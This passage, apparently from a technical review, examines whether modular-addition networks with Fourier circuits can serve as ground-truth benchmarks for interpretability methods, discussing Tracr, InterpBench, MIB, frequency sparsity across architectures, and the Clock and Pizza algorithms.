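The most surprising results in the ablation table are the losses below the full network's 2.41 × 10⁻⁷. Replacing the network's logits with five fitted cosines cuts the loss by about 80 percent. The formula seems to perform the task better than the network does, but this may not be the strongest evidence that the network uses the circuit.

If the formula described the network exactly, though, the loss would not change, because the same logits give the same loss. Even an improvement therefore shows that the formula and the network produce different outputs. It also shows that the 5 percent of the network's output that the formula leaves out mostly gets in the way of the right answer. That 5 percent may be left over from memorisation or be a by-product of ReLU, and we cannot determine which from the loss alone.

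A low loss is also easy to reach without describing the network. If we replace the logits with a very large number for the right answer and zero for all the others, the loss falls practically to zero, and it would do so for any network trained on this task, even one that answered at random. That replacement captures the task ground truth, the rule behind the correct answers, but not the algorithm ground truth, the procedure the network follows. Similarly, the lower loss from the five cosines shows that the formula is a good solution to modular addition, but not that this network uses it. The case that it does has to rest on other evidence, such as Nanda and colleagues' findings that the same frequencies appear in the embedding, the attention heads and the neurons, and that removing them destroys the network's performance.

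The small size of the improvements is another reason for caution. Nanda and colleagues treated the effect of removing the skip connection as negligible, but on the logit scale that effect (−1.33) is about as large as the improvements they report for their stricter replacements (+1.20 to +1.63). If the effect is too small to matter, the improvements can't matter much either. The rise to 5.27 when the ten directions are removed is far larger.

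The same difficulty arises in causal scrubbing, which tests an explanation by swapping in activations from other inputs where the explanation implies that this should not matter. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* scores explanations by the percentage of the original performance that remains after the swaps, and notes that this can exceed 100 percent. A comment on *practical pitfalls of causal scrubbing* points out that the swaps may improve the model's performance on some inputs and worsen it on others, so that the two effects cancel in the average loss, which hides the explanation's errors.

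A stricter check would compare the formula's logits with the network's own, pair by pair, and count a deviation as an error even where it helps. By that standard, the five cosines are a close approximation with a known remainder. If they were used as a reference circuit, a method that correctly reported part of the remainder would score lower for it, even though the remainder is part of the network.

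## Why these models were proposed as benchmarks

An interpretability method takes a trained network and returns a claim about how it works, such as a list of important attention heads, a set of directions or a description in words. When the network is a large language model, nobody can tell whether the claim is right, because nobody knows how the model does the task. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, point out that the same problem affects the tests researchers use to check such claims. Different kinds of ablation give different results for the same circuit. To learn which test to trust, researchers would have to see whether it accepts true circuits and rejects false ones, but they don't have the true circuits of the models they care about.

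*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that interpretability research lacks widely accepted benchmarks and that researchers judge different methods by different measures, which makes improvements hard to compare. It suggests toy models with known mechanisms as one possible solution, but leaves open whether explanations of a network have an objective ground truth. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) calls the absence of a reliable ground truth a persistent bottleneck.

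### Three kinds of ground truth

Part of the difficulty is that "ground truth" can mean three things. Task ground truth is the rule that generated the correct answers. It takes no work to establish, because the researcher chose the rule before training. For modular addition, a one-line program can print the whole table of answers.

Algorithm ground truth is the procedure a network follows to produce its answers. The task rule doesn't determine this procedure, since a network could get the whole table right by storing every entry or by adding angles. Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Crafting polysemantic transformer benchmarks with known circuits*, give a simpler example, the sum of three numbers. A network could add the first two and then the third, or add all three at once, and the outputs would be the same. Training could produce either of these procedures or one that nobody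 has thought of.

Researchers can test such a hypothesis with an interchange intervention, which replaces some of a network's activations on one input with its activations on another. Suppose we think that a certain attention head holds the sum of the first two numbers. We run the network on 2, 3 and 4, but give that head the activations it had on 10, 20 and 30. If we are right, the network should output 30 + 4 = 34. The task rule gives 9 for the first input and 60 for the second, but we need a hypothesis about the algorithm to predict the output for the mixture.

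Implementation ground truth specifies which weights, neurons and directions carry out each step of the algorithm. In Nanda and colleagues' main network, it includes the five key frequencies, the two attention heads that form products and the 44 neurons that work at frequency 14. These details differ between networks that use the same algorithm.

The training data provides ground truth only for the task, so researchers have to study each trained network to establish its algorithm and how the network implements it. A network may not even have learned the rule behind its labels, as was the case with a transformer that Stephen Casper set as a challenge for interpretability researchers.

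Knowing a task does not mean knowing the algorithm a network uses to solve it, though this is easy to overlook when the task is very familiar. Neel Nanda argued in 2022 that with algorithmic tasks we know the exact ground truth about the data and the optimal solution. He also admitted that he had not expected a network to use Fourier transforms for modular addition.

### The case for algorithmic tasks

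Nanda argued that these tasks are good for practising interpretability and improving interpretability tools, because the networks are tiny, do one thing and often do it by a clean computation. He also suggested using them to test methods that check explanations, such as causal scrubbing. If we already understand a network, we can give the method a correct explanation and several wrong ones and see which it accepts.

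But he didn't recommend the work very strongly. He was "less excited" about interpreting algorithmic tasks than about some other kinds of open problem, and guessed that none of the Fourier details would carry over to other tasks. He was excited about using small models to explain a puzzling phenomenon, as he had done with grokking.

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) comes close to the use he suggested. It proposes axioms that an explanation of a network should satisfy and applies them to Nanda and colleagues' account of modular addition. The account satisfies the axioms, but results from a simple method of grouping the network's continuous values into discrete ones indicate that the account does not fully capture the network's behaviour. It is hard to say whether this tests the axioms or the account, because either could have been at fault if the account had failed. To test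 the axioms, we would need to be sure of the account on other grounds and also try explanations we know to be wrong.

The most explicit proposal is in *Seeing is Believing* (2023), which calls algorithmic datasets "ideal for benchmarking mechanistic interpretability methods" because they are mathematically well understood. Its first example is addition modulo 59. However, the mathematics of modular addition provides only the task ground truth. For the algorithm, the paper relies on Nanda and colleagues' reverse engineering. It also says that such earlier work usually leaves unclear which neurons are useful and how the network as a whole is organised, so much of the implementation ground truth was missing. Its remedy is a training method that pushes networks towards a visibly modular structure.

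*Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) uses modular addition for a similar reason: researchers already understand well what a good solution should look like. This helps them know what to look for, but it may also lead them to stop looking once they have found it.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) considers which networks should serve as model organisms for interpretability. Biologists study a few species, such as fruit flies and mice, in great depth and apply what they learn to others. An ideal network for this role would be open source, cheap, easy to use, and representative of a broad range of systems. Others should be able to repeat its training, and it should exist in several versions with different random seeds. According to the review, the transformers that do modular addition meet only some of these criteria, and so does GPT-2, an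 early language model from OpenAI. The modular addition networks are cheap and easy to reproduce, since anyone can train many of them, but they may not be representative of other systems.

### Compiling a program into weights

The most direct way to get a known circuit is to write one. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler that turns programs written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute, into transformer weights. The compiler lists the program's operations and works out which values each variable can take. It then turns operations on a single position into MLPs and operations that move information between positions into attention heads. Each variable gets its own directions, orthogonal to those of every other variable.

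One program computes, at every position, the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". The compiled model's vectors have 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the inputs, one records whether the current symbol is an "x", and one holds the fraction. Researchers can work out such a model's algorithm and implementation from the program and the compiler, without investigating the model itself.

The drawback of compiled models is that their weights look nothing like those of a trained network. Gupta and colleagues note that most of the weights and activations in a compiled model are zero. Its variables also line up with single dimensions, so a method that inspects one dimension at a time would do well on it and might fail elsewhere. Lindner and colleagues therefore advise treating success on compiled models as a minimum bar.

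Modular addition also shows how different compiled and learned algorithms can be. When Tracr combines two categorical variables, the first layer of the MLP encodes every possible pair and the second looks up the result. A direct program for addition modulo 113 would therefore compile into a table of 12,769 pairs. We would know this circuit exactly, but it would be the memorised solution, whereas the trained network computes the sum with 512 neurons and a few waves. A benchmark made only of compiled programs can't test whether a method would discover an algorithm that the benchmark's designers had not thought of.

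Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by compressing the vectors into fewer dimensions. They froze the original weights and trained a single matrix that maps the large space to a smaller one, with a penalty for departing from the compiled model's output at each layer. The model for fractions worked as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. A compressed model for sorting numbers reached nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the originals, where 1 means they point in the same direction. The compiled model had stored each number's target position as one of several separate symbols, while the compressed model appeared to store it as a single quantity.

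Even this small amount of training made the compiler's labels inaccurate, and the inaccuracy could not be detected from performance on the task. Lindner and colleagues call this a setback because the labels are no longer exact ground truth. It also suggests that we can infer little about the algorithm of a network whose weights all come from training.

They mention reverse-engineered circuits, including the one for modular addition, as a more realistic alternative to compiled models. But they warn that such circuits take a lot of work to identify and that our knowledge of them can be incomplete or inaccurate even after careful analysis. Their example is the induction head, an attention head that helps a model continue a repeated pattern. Later work had to modify the original explanation of these heads even for small attention-only models.

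### Training a network to follow a given circuit

As a compromise, Gupta and colleagues built InterpBench, a benchmark of 86 small transformers that they trained to follow circuits chosen in advance. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program. The last follows a simplified version of the GPT-2 circuit that picks the correct one of two names to complete a sentence.

Gupta and colleagues built on interchange intervention training, which assigns each step of the chosen circuit to a part of the new network. Training applies the same interchange intervention to the circuit and the network, and penalises the network when its answer differs from the circuit's. But it never intervenes on the parts of the network that have no assigned step, so these parts can contribute to the answer undetected. To prevent this, Gupta and colleagues also intervened on the unassigned parts and penalised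 any change in the answer. They trained the 16 models in their main evaluation until both kinds of intervention gave the intended answer every time on a validation set.

The resulting weights are distributed much like those of ordinarily trained networks. A circuit-finding method also behaved more like it does on ordinary networks when run on these models than when run on compiled ones. In tests against the known circuits, ACDC, which finds a circuit by intervening on connections, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's parts (p ≈ 0.0004). Earlier comparisons, mostly on circuits worked out by hand, had found no significant difference between the two.

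There are two reasons to be careful with this ranking. First, the models had very small gradients, possibly because of the strict training, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may have put subnetwork probing and other gradient-based methods at a disadvantage. If so, the benchmark partly measures how well a method works on models trained in an unusual way. Second, the circuits may not be entirely correct, because parts of the model outside them affected the answers when Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with zeros. They note, however, that many researchers consider this kind of ablation unreliable.

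Anders and Garriga-Alonso found another possible loophole. The original procedure intervenes on one unassigned part at a time, so two such parts could learn to compensate for each other. They changed it to intervene on a random subset that contains, on average, half of the unassigned parts. They also trained networks in which several circuits share an MLP, hoping that single neurons would take on unrelated roles, as they do in language models. They did not get to test whether this had happened.

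The reference circuits in InterpBench specify which attention head or MLP carries out a step, but not which neurons or directions inside it. Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network would make a poor test at that level, because all four heads and the only MLP take part in the circuit. The network is attractive as a benchmark because of its finer detail of waves, frequency planes and groups of neurons.

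*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses InterpBench to grade language model agents' explanations of what the parts of a circuit do. It takes the correct explanations from the underlying RASP programs.

### Scoring methods without a reference circuit

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, work mainly with actual language models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. They have no reference circuits for these models, so they measure how much of a model's behaviour a proposed circuit reproduces when activations from an altered input replace everything outside it. For a circuit C in a network N, they define faithfulness as

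f = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(N) − m(∅)].

Here m is the difference between the logits for the correct answers to the original and altered inputs, and ∅ is the network with every component ablated. A circuit that preserves the full network's logit difference has f = 1. Mueller and colleagues compute f for circuits of many sizes and summarise the curve in two scores. The first is the area under the curve, which improves when circuits include parts that help the model. The second is the area between the curve and 1, which improves when circuits closely match the full network, including the parts that make it worse. A circuit that outperforms the full network, as the five cosines did for modular addition, does better on the first score and worse on the second.

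Neither score measures whether the circuit is the right one. Mueller and colleagues write that with a known circuit they could count how many connections a method gets right, so they added one InterpBench-style model for the sentence-completion task. For that model, they report the probability that a connection inside the circuit gets a higher importance score than one outside it.

Testing each connection with an intervention gave the best faithfulness score on GPT-2, 0.02 on a scale where 0 is perfect. But on the model with the known circuit, where higher scores are better, the same method scored 0.28, below the 0.44 of random importance scores. The faithfulness score on GPT-2 didn't reveal a problem, though the comparison doesn't prove that faithfulness is misleading, because the networks are different and Mueller and colleagues ran this slow method on fewer examples than the others.

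A second part of MIB tests whether methods can locate a specific variable inside a model. For the addition of two-digit numbers, Mueller and colleagues assumed that the model carries the one, as people do on paper, and looked for the carry. Even with the best baseline method and layer, interventions had the predicted outcome only 46 percent of the time in Gemma-2 and 66 percent in Llama-3.1. On multiple-choice questions, the best methods reached 99 or 100 percent when used to locate the answer symbol. The methods may have missed the carry in the addition task, or the models may add without using one. The low scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because Mueller and colleagues know the correct answers to the task but only have a hypothesis about the algorithm.

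The approaches differ in where the weights come from and in how we know the algorithm:

| Networks | Source of the weights | Source of the reference algorithm | Detail of the reference circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracr | Compiler | The program itself | Single directions |
| InterpBench | Training with interventions | A circuit chosen before training | Heads, MLPs or whole layers |
| Language models in MIB | Ordinary training | Hypotheses about some variables | No full reference circuit |
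| Modular addition transformers | Ordinary training | Reverse engineering after training | Directions and neurons, with gaps |

Modular addition transformers are the only models discussed here that are trained in the ordinary way and have a detailed reference circuit. But that circuit comes from interpretability research, so it can be wrong in ways that a compiled program can't.

### The argument in four premises

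The argument for using trained Fourier networks as benchmarks needs four premises:

1. Training on modular addition regularly produces a sparse Fourier circuit.
2. Researchers know which algorithm a given trained network uses.
3. Researchers can mark a method's output against the reference circuit.
4. Good marks on these networks predict that a method will be useful on larger models.

A benchmark needs many networks, because a method could do well on a single one by luck or by being tuned to it. If only some training runs produced the circuit, researchers who kept only those runs would be selecting networks that fit their account, and a method that always looks for waves would seem more reliable than it is. The recurrent networks in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* also learned Fourier multiplication, which is some evidence that the circuit is not limited to transformers.

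The premise about the algorithm matters most, because if it is wrong, a worse method can outscore a better one. Suppose a benchmark has 100 networks and its official answer for all of them is Fourier multiplication, but 20 actually use something else. A method that identifies every network's algorithm correctly scores 80, while a program that prints the formula for Fourier multiplication without looking at the network scores 100. This could happen in practice, since *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) cites work in which networks learned other algorithms for the same task, sometimes several in parallel. Yip and colleagues call modular addition a classic testbed, but caution that showing that a model uses a stated algorithm rather than another would take significantly more validation.

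A program that always prints the same answer would fail a benchmark that asks for the key frequencies, because a blind guess would almost never be right. But two networks can use the same frequencies and combine the inputs differently, so a benchmark that grades only the frequencies tests knowledge of the implementation but not of the algorithm.

Scoring is also difficult because methods return different kinds of output. One may return connections between components, another a set of directions and a third a paragraph of text, and someone has to translate each into the terms of the reference circuit. Even a set of directions can be hard to score, because different pairs can describe the same structure. If we shift the cosine and sine of a frequency by the same phase, we get two other directions that span the same plane and carry the same information. A method that returns the shifted pair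 is correct, but a scoring rule that accepts only the original pair would mark it wrong. *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning* (2026) already uses Fourier structure to judge other tools and reports negative results for sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a few directions from a large learned set.

The last premise is that results on the benchmark tell researchers something about the models they want to understand. Gupta and colleagues defend a modest version of it for InterpBench, arguing that a method that can't find the circuit in a tiny model won't give faithful results on a state-of-the-art one. Failing the benchmark would then count against a method, even if passing it didn't show that the method works on larger models. Lindner and colleagues are less sure, because some methods might rely on features of real models that compiled ones lack.

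Sparse autoencoders illustrate this disagreement. They are mainly meant to separate features in superposition, where a network stores more features than it has dimensions. Gupta and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of their evaluation because the small models they used have too few features for a meaningful test. The same concern applies to modular addition, where the key frequencies need only a small part of the embedding. A sparse autoencoder that failed there might still work where superposition is common. *Sparse Transformer* objects that toy models do not process natural language, so it is unclear how findings from them transfer. It proposes training language models whose units are interpretable by design and using those units as the reference.

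To test the last premise directly, researchers could rank several methods on Fourier networks and check whether the ranking holds on a larger model. They could measure success on the larger model without knowing its circuit, for example by testing how well each method's findings let them predict what the model does on new inputs, or change one behaviour without affecting others.

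## How regularly training produces a sparse Fourier circuit

Networks that learn modular addition usually compute with sine and cosine waves, but the number of frequencies varies widely. The transformers that Nanda and colleagues trained each used three to five, while some simpler networks use every available frequency.

### Repeating the original experiment

Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of their main network from other random seeds. All four learned the task with a few key frequencies:

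| Run | Key frequencies |
|---|---|
| Main network | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 |
| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 |

Only the frequencies 31, 42 and 52 appear in more than one run. In the four new networks, a single wave in a + b explains 93 to 99 percent of the variance in each weighted sum of neurons that feeds the logits. Removing all other frequencies from the logits lowered the loss by 70 to 74 percent, about as much as in the main network.

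Five successful runs can't rule out exceptions, because even if a fifth of all runs failed to produce the circuit, five in a row would still succeed about a third of the time. Nanda and colleagues also tried other architectures, primes and regularisation methods, and report that their models generally learn "variants" of the same algorithm with different numbers of key frequencies. These variants could also differ in how the networks combine a and b.

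### Other kinds of network

A recurrent network reads its input one symbol at a time, updating a single state vector at each step. The network in *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* has a state of 256 numbers and learned addition modulo 113 from 30 percent of the pairs. The same six frequencies dominate its embedding, states and output weights, although the architecture doesn't require these parts to share frequencies. Repeated runs with 30 to 70 percent of the pairs produced six to eight frequencies, but the article doesn't give the number of runs.

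This network's six frequencies are partly redundant. Removing any one of them left accuracy at 99.4 percent or higher, so anyone who tested them one at a time and looked only at accuracy would conclude that none of them mattered. Removing three lowered accuracy to 87.3 percent, removing four lowered it to 28.3 percent, and removing all six reduced it to chance.

Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, trained networks without attention that feed a learned embedding into an MLP with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Usually three to five frequencies survived training. The average number across 100 random trials rose with the modulus. It also rose as they increased the embedding from 16 to 128 dimensions. The network could not do the task when they kept only one frequency. Its loss was still high with two frequencies and close to zero with three.

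Diffusion models, which generate images by removing random noise in steps, can also learn the task. In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) represented the numbers 0 to 22 by pictures of the letters A to W. They trained a one-layer diffusion transformer to take the pictures for two numbers, a and b, and draw the letter for their sum. When each number has one fixed picture, the attention layer uses four of the eleven possible frequencies. The input to the next nonlinear step consists mostly of products of a wave in a and a wave in b, with the signs that the angle-addition identities require.

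The model has no unembedding, so Kim and colleagues had to estimate which directions feed the output by recording activations while the correct picture was already in place. This is less direct than reading the directions from the weights, as Nanda and colleagues did. Kim and colleagues report the same qualitative pattern for other moduli and for a second set of characters.

*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* tested whether coarse weights would lead to a different solution by restricting most weights to −1 and +1, or to −1, 0 and +1, in a transformer the same size as Nanda and colleagues'. A few key frequencies still stood out in the embedding, but with more noise, and single-frequency polynomials fitted the neurons less well. The embedding and unembedding tables, which store the waves, kept their ordinary weights because the network would not train otherwise.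 The experiment therefore doesn't show whether a fully binary network could form the circuit. The paper also doesn't establish which algorithm its networks learned.

### Networks that use every frequency

In all of these networks except the diffusion model, the numbers pass through a learned embedding shared by all later parts of the network. Other studies use one-hot inputs, where each number has its own input line, set to 1 when the number is present and 0 otherwise. Each neuron therefore has its own weight for each number and can store any wave without affecting the other neurons.

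He et al. trained a network of this type with 512 ReLU neurons on addition modulo 23. Each neuron ended up with a single frequency, but together they covered all eleven frequencies. In *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, Swaroop (2026) trained networks with 256 neurons on addition modulo 97 and found, in 15 runs, that the neurons' frequencies were spread roughly evenly from 1 to 48.

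| Network | Modulus | Frequencies in use | Frequencies available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 113 | 3 to 5 | 56 |
| Recurrent network | 113 | 6 to 8 | 56 |
| Diffusion transformer | 23 | 4 | 11 |
| 512 neurons, one-hot inputs | 23 | 11 | 11 |
| 256 neurons, one-hot inputs | 97 | about 48 | 48 |

"Sparse" can therefore describe either a neuron or a whole network. In the one-hot networks, the neurons are sparse in the Fourier basis, but the network as a whole is not. If a benchmark task is to identify the key frequencies, the answer "all of them" would be correct for every one of these networks.

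The shared embedding may explain the difference. Each frequency needs two directions in the embedding, and every neuron reads from that same embedding, so the frequencies compete across the whole network. With one-hot inputs, they compete only within each neuron. Ding and colleagues' finding that larger embeddings keep more frequencies fits this explanation. But lack of room can't be the full reason, because the transformers' embeddings have 128 dimensions and 56 frequencies need only 112. The studies also differ in modulus, width and training data. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* leaves the cause of the sparsity to future work.

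### What the circuit needs in order to form

Like Nanda and colleagues' networks, the binary and ternary transformers did not grok without weight decay. Weaker weight decay also made Nanda and colleagues' networks take much longer to grok. But the need for regularisation may depend on the architecture and the amount of training data. According to Swaroop, Andrey Gromov found periodic weights in ReLU networks with one hidden layer that he trained by plain gradient descent without regularisation (*Grokking modular arithmetic*, 2023).

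Too much weight decay is also a problem. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports four settings for a two-layer network that trained on 80 percent of the pairs, with random labels on a tenth of its training data:

| Weight decay | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training labels, including the random ones; 0 percent on unseen pairs |
| 0.0001 | Nearly 100 percent on the correct labels, the random labels and the unseen pairs |
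| 0.0005 | Generalises well and ignores the random labels |
| 0.001 | Does not learn the task |

The networks with weight decay of 0.0001 and 0.0005 would perform similarly on unseen pairs. But the one with 0.0001 has also stored hundreds of arbitrary answers, so a complete description of it would have to include more than the Fourier circuit.

The network also needs enough neurons and data. Swaroop's networks reached high accuracy modulo 97 only with at least 96 neurons. With 256 neurons, they reached near-perfect accuracy for six of the seven other moduli he tried, including three that aren't prime. The exception was 61, the smallest, possibly because training on 30 percent of its table provides only about 1,100 pairs.

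A network can learn to add without a sparse embedding. Ding and colleagues froze the embedding at its random starting values and trained only the MLP. The test loss fell sharply once the embedding had at least as many dimensions as there are numbers. With that many dimensions, a weighted sum of a number's random coordinates can reproduce any function of the number, including every cosine and sine. Searching only the embedding table for waves would reveal nothing unusual in such a network.

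Researchers can also train a network to be sparser. In *Sparse Fourier Regularization for Modular Arithmetic Models*, Dalal, Rathod and Rangamani penalise the absolute size of the Fourier coefficients in the embedding and unembedding, and report up to three times faster training. This method could provide cleaner circuits for a benchmark, but part of the pattern would come from the penalty, and the networks would be less like ordinary ones.

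### Other operations

Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers on many operations modulo 97, with three random seeds for each. Addition again gave a few strong frequencies. Subtraction also gave a sparse embedding, but the weights from the neurons to the logits favoured cosines over sines. They then froze the inner layers of a transformer trained on subtraction and trained a new embedding and unembedding around them. The frozen layers did not help, even when the new task was also subtraction.

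For multiplication, by contrast, the embedding and output weights used all the frequencies about equally. Furuta and colleagues measured the weights in the Fourier basis for addition, so the result doesn't show whether the multiplication networks are sparse in their own basis. Multiplication modulo 97 amounts to adding exponents modulo 96, so its natural waves are waves in the exponents. By a classical result in number theory, any such wave except the constant has exactly equal strength at every nonzero frequency of the additive basis. A network with a single wave in the exponents would therefore produce the same flat pattern.

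For polynomials, the result depended on the formula:

| Operation | Smallest share of pairs that was enough | Pattern in the additive Fourier basis |
|---|---|---|
| (a + b)² | 30 percent | Sparse embedding |
| ab + a + b | 30 percent | All frequencies, as for multiplication |
| a² + ab + b² | 80 percent | No sparse embedding when trained on 30 percent |
| a³ + ab | 90 percent | Not analysed in detail |

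The first two are closely related to addition and multiplication, since ab + a + b equals (a + 1)(b + 1) − 1. Furuta and colleagues saw no clear pattern in operations the network failed to learn, but they also say they can't give exact algorithms for most of the operations it did learn. Their results support using addition as a source of reference circuits much more than modular arithmetic in general.

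Dalal and colleagues found that when one network is trained on several operations, addition and subtraction use the same frequencies, while addition and multiplication are mixed in the same embedding dimensions. This mixing makes it harder to intervene on one without affecting the other. They separated the two by applying their penalty to distinct groups of dimensions.

### Why training favours waves

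The margin is the smallest amount by which the right answer's score exceeds any wrong answer's score, across all input pairs. Weight decay penalizes large weights, so training favors weights that give a large margin for their size.

Suppose the strengths of the frequencies add up to 1. In the cosine formula, each cosine sums to −1 over the p − 1 wrong answers, so the average lead is p/(p − 1) whichever frequencies the network uses. The smallest lead is largest when it equals this average, which requires all the leads to be equal and therefore every frequency to have equal strength. The smallest lead is then 1.009 for p = 113, compared with 0.48 for the main network's five frequencies.

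Depen Morwani and colleagues developed a full theory along these lines in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023). It covers networks with one hidden layer and, as He and colleagues note, uses a nonstandard measure of weight size. Swaroop credits an article by Chenyang Li and colleagues on sums of several inputs with a related proof for networks with one hidden layer and polynomial activations. These theories explain why waves are a good use of limited weights, but they favour networks that use every frequency, so they fit the one-hot networks better than the transformers.

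A solution can be optimal without training finding it, so other work follows how the weights change during training. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* starts from the training data. In modular addition, for any fixed a, the answer is always b shifted by a. Shifting a wave around the circle changes its phase but not its frequency, and the Fourier waves are the only patterns that behave this way under all shifts. When the weights are small, the main part of the gradient depends on the data only through these shifts, so each frequency grows almost independently of the others.

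Let u, v and w be the strengths of one frequency in a neuron's weights for a, for b and for the answers. Once their phases line up, the equations are approximately

du/dt = Cvw − λu, dv/dt = Cuw − λv, dw/dt = Cuv − λw,

where C is a positive constant and λ is the weight decay. If all three strengths equal m, they reduce to dm/dt = Cm² − λm. The frequency grows if m starts above λ/C and dies out if it starts below, so weight decay acts as a threshold.

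Small initial differences also become decisive. Without weight decay, the solution is m(t) = m₀/(1 − Cm₀t), which goes to infinity at time 1/(Cm₀). If one frequency in a neuron starts 20 percent stronger than another, the weaker one has grown only sixfold by the time the stronger one goes to infinity. The approximation fails once the weights are no longer small, but by then one frequency already dominates the neuron.

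The derivation applies to two-layer networks with one-hot inputs, small starting weights and an activation function that is smooth near zero, which excludes ReLU. Unlike earlier work, it does not assume in advance that the Fourier basis is the right one. The same method predicts the frequencies for XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit, and experiments matched the prediction.

He and colleagues had already described this competition as a lottery, in which each frequency's ticket is its starting strength and phase. How fast a frequency grows in a neuron depends on the difference 2φ − ψ, where φ is the input phase and ψ is the output phase. Growth is fastest when the difference is zero. Otherwise, the phases first have to shift until they line up. They call the cancellation of unwanted terms across neurons "majority voting".

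They analysed training mainly with squaring in place of ReLU because squaring is easier to handle mathematically. To test this substitution, they trained a network with ReLU and then changed its activation function. Accuracy stayed at 100 percent with the absolute value or the square, but fell to about 4 percent with x or x³, which is chance for 23 answers. ReLU(x) is half of x plus half of |x|, and the x term cancels across the neurons, so only the |x| term matters.

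Ding and colleagues tested the idea that frequencies compete in networks with a learned embedding. Across 10 starting embeddings with 50 runs each, a frequency's initial strength correlated at 0.85 with how often it survived. Strengthening an arbitrary frequency well above the rest made it survive almost every time, which is better evidence than the correlation because they changed the starting strength themselves. However, when they made two frequencies strong and almost erased the rest, training sometimes revived one of the nearly erased ones.

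A simple classifier that used only a frequency's initial strength and early growth predicted survival with 83.8 percent accuracy. If four of the 29 frequencies for p = 59 survive, always predicting that a frequency will die is right 86 percent of the time. The classifier's accuracy is therefore informative only if Ding and colleagues tested it on similar numbers of surviving and dying frequencies.

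None of these theories covers a complete transformer with attention, a learned embedding and training on 30 percent of the pairs. They make it unsurprising that transformers learn waves, but we still need experiments to find the number of frequencies.

### Square waves and networks that fail the task

Weights can deviate from a cosine even when every neuron has a single frequency. Swaroop found that the input weights in his ReLU networks are close to square waves. They stay near one positive value for half a cycle and near one negative value for the other half, with intermediate values only around the switch.

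Training may produce square waves because they work slightly better with ReLU. Swaroop built networks by hand with 256 neurons and random phases, and reached 98.5 percent accuracy with square input waves and 97.9 percent with cosines. When he used squaring instead of ReLU, cosines were better. He also trained networks with four other activation functions, and none produced square waves.

The shape affects how researchers should score a method. An ideal square wave of frequency k also contains a wave of frequency 3k at a third of the amplitude and one of frequency 5k at a fifth. For p = 97 and k = 20, these appear at frequencies 37 and 3, so a method could report three frequencies for a neuron that has a single repeating pattern. A cosine with exactly the right frequency and phase explains only about 81 percent of the variance of a perfect square wave.

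Swaroop's most surprising result concerns networks that never learned to add. He gave some of them random wrong labels for up to 30 percent of their training pairs. At the highest level, their accuracy on unseen pairs was 0.40 percent, below the 1 percent expected from guessing. He then read the strongest frequency and the phases from each neuron's weights, and built a new network with ideal square waves as input weights and cosines as output weights. He did the same with networks that had only just memorised their training data:

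| Network | Wrong labels | Accuracy of the trained network | Accuracy of the rebuilt network |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of training | None | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| End of training | 30 percent | 0.40% | 95.8% |
| Just after memorising | None | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| Just after memorising | 30 percent | 0.10% | 67.6% |

These are averages over 15 runs. The same procedure on random weights gave about 1 percent, so the rebuilt network's accuracy depends on something training put into the weights.

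That something is the relation between the phases. In neurons with a clear wave, the output phase equals the sum of the two input phases. This relation is nearly enough on its own, since Swaroop's hand-built networks reach 98.5 percent accuracy with phases for a and b that he picked at random. The 95.8 percent is therefore evidence that most of the failed network's neurons have roughly the right phases, but not that the network can add, because the rebuilding also removes all other frequencies and gives every neuron the same strength. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and constant terms of the networks that had only memorised their data, the rebuilt accuracy fell to between 37 and 63 percent.

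This complicates the choice of negative examples for a benchmark, which needs networks without the circuit to test whether a method reports circuits that aren't there. A network that fails on nearly every unseen pair may still contain parts of the circuit. Swaroop's failed networks have matching frequencies and phases, so a benchmark that labelled them "no circuit" would mark a method wrong for correctly finding those features. Networks with random weights are a safer negative example. For trained networks, the reference has to record separately whether the weights contain the parts of the circuit and whether the network's answers depend on them.

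## Clock and Pizza: two algorithms with the same frequencies

A network's key frequencies don't identify its algorithm, even when its answers are known to depend on them. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) describe two ways to add numbers with the same waves. They call Nanda and colleagues' Fourier multiplication algorithm the Clock, and a different procedure they found in closely related transformers the Pizza. Networks of both kinds get every answer right, so they are a hard test of the premise that researchers know which algorithm a trained network uses.

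### Multiplying the embeddings or adding them

Both algorithms first place each number x at the point (cos wx, sin wx) on a circle, where w = 2πk/p for frequency k. The Clock multiplies the coordinates of a by those of b, then uses the angle-addition identities to combine the products into the point at angle w(a + b). Its score for an answer c at this frequency is cos(w(a + b − c)).

The Pizza adds the two points instead:

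(cos wa + cos wb, sin wa + sin wb) = 2 cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2)).

The result is a vector at half the Clock's angle, and its length depends on how far apart a and b are on the circle. Halving this vector gives the midpoint between the two points. These midpoints are scattered over the inside of the circle, while the Clock uses only points on the rim.

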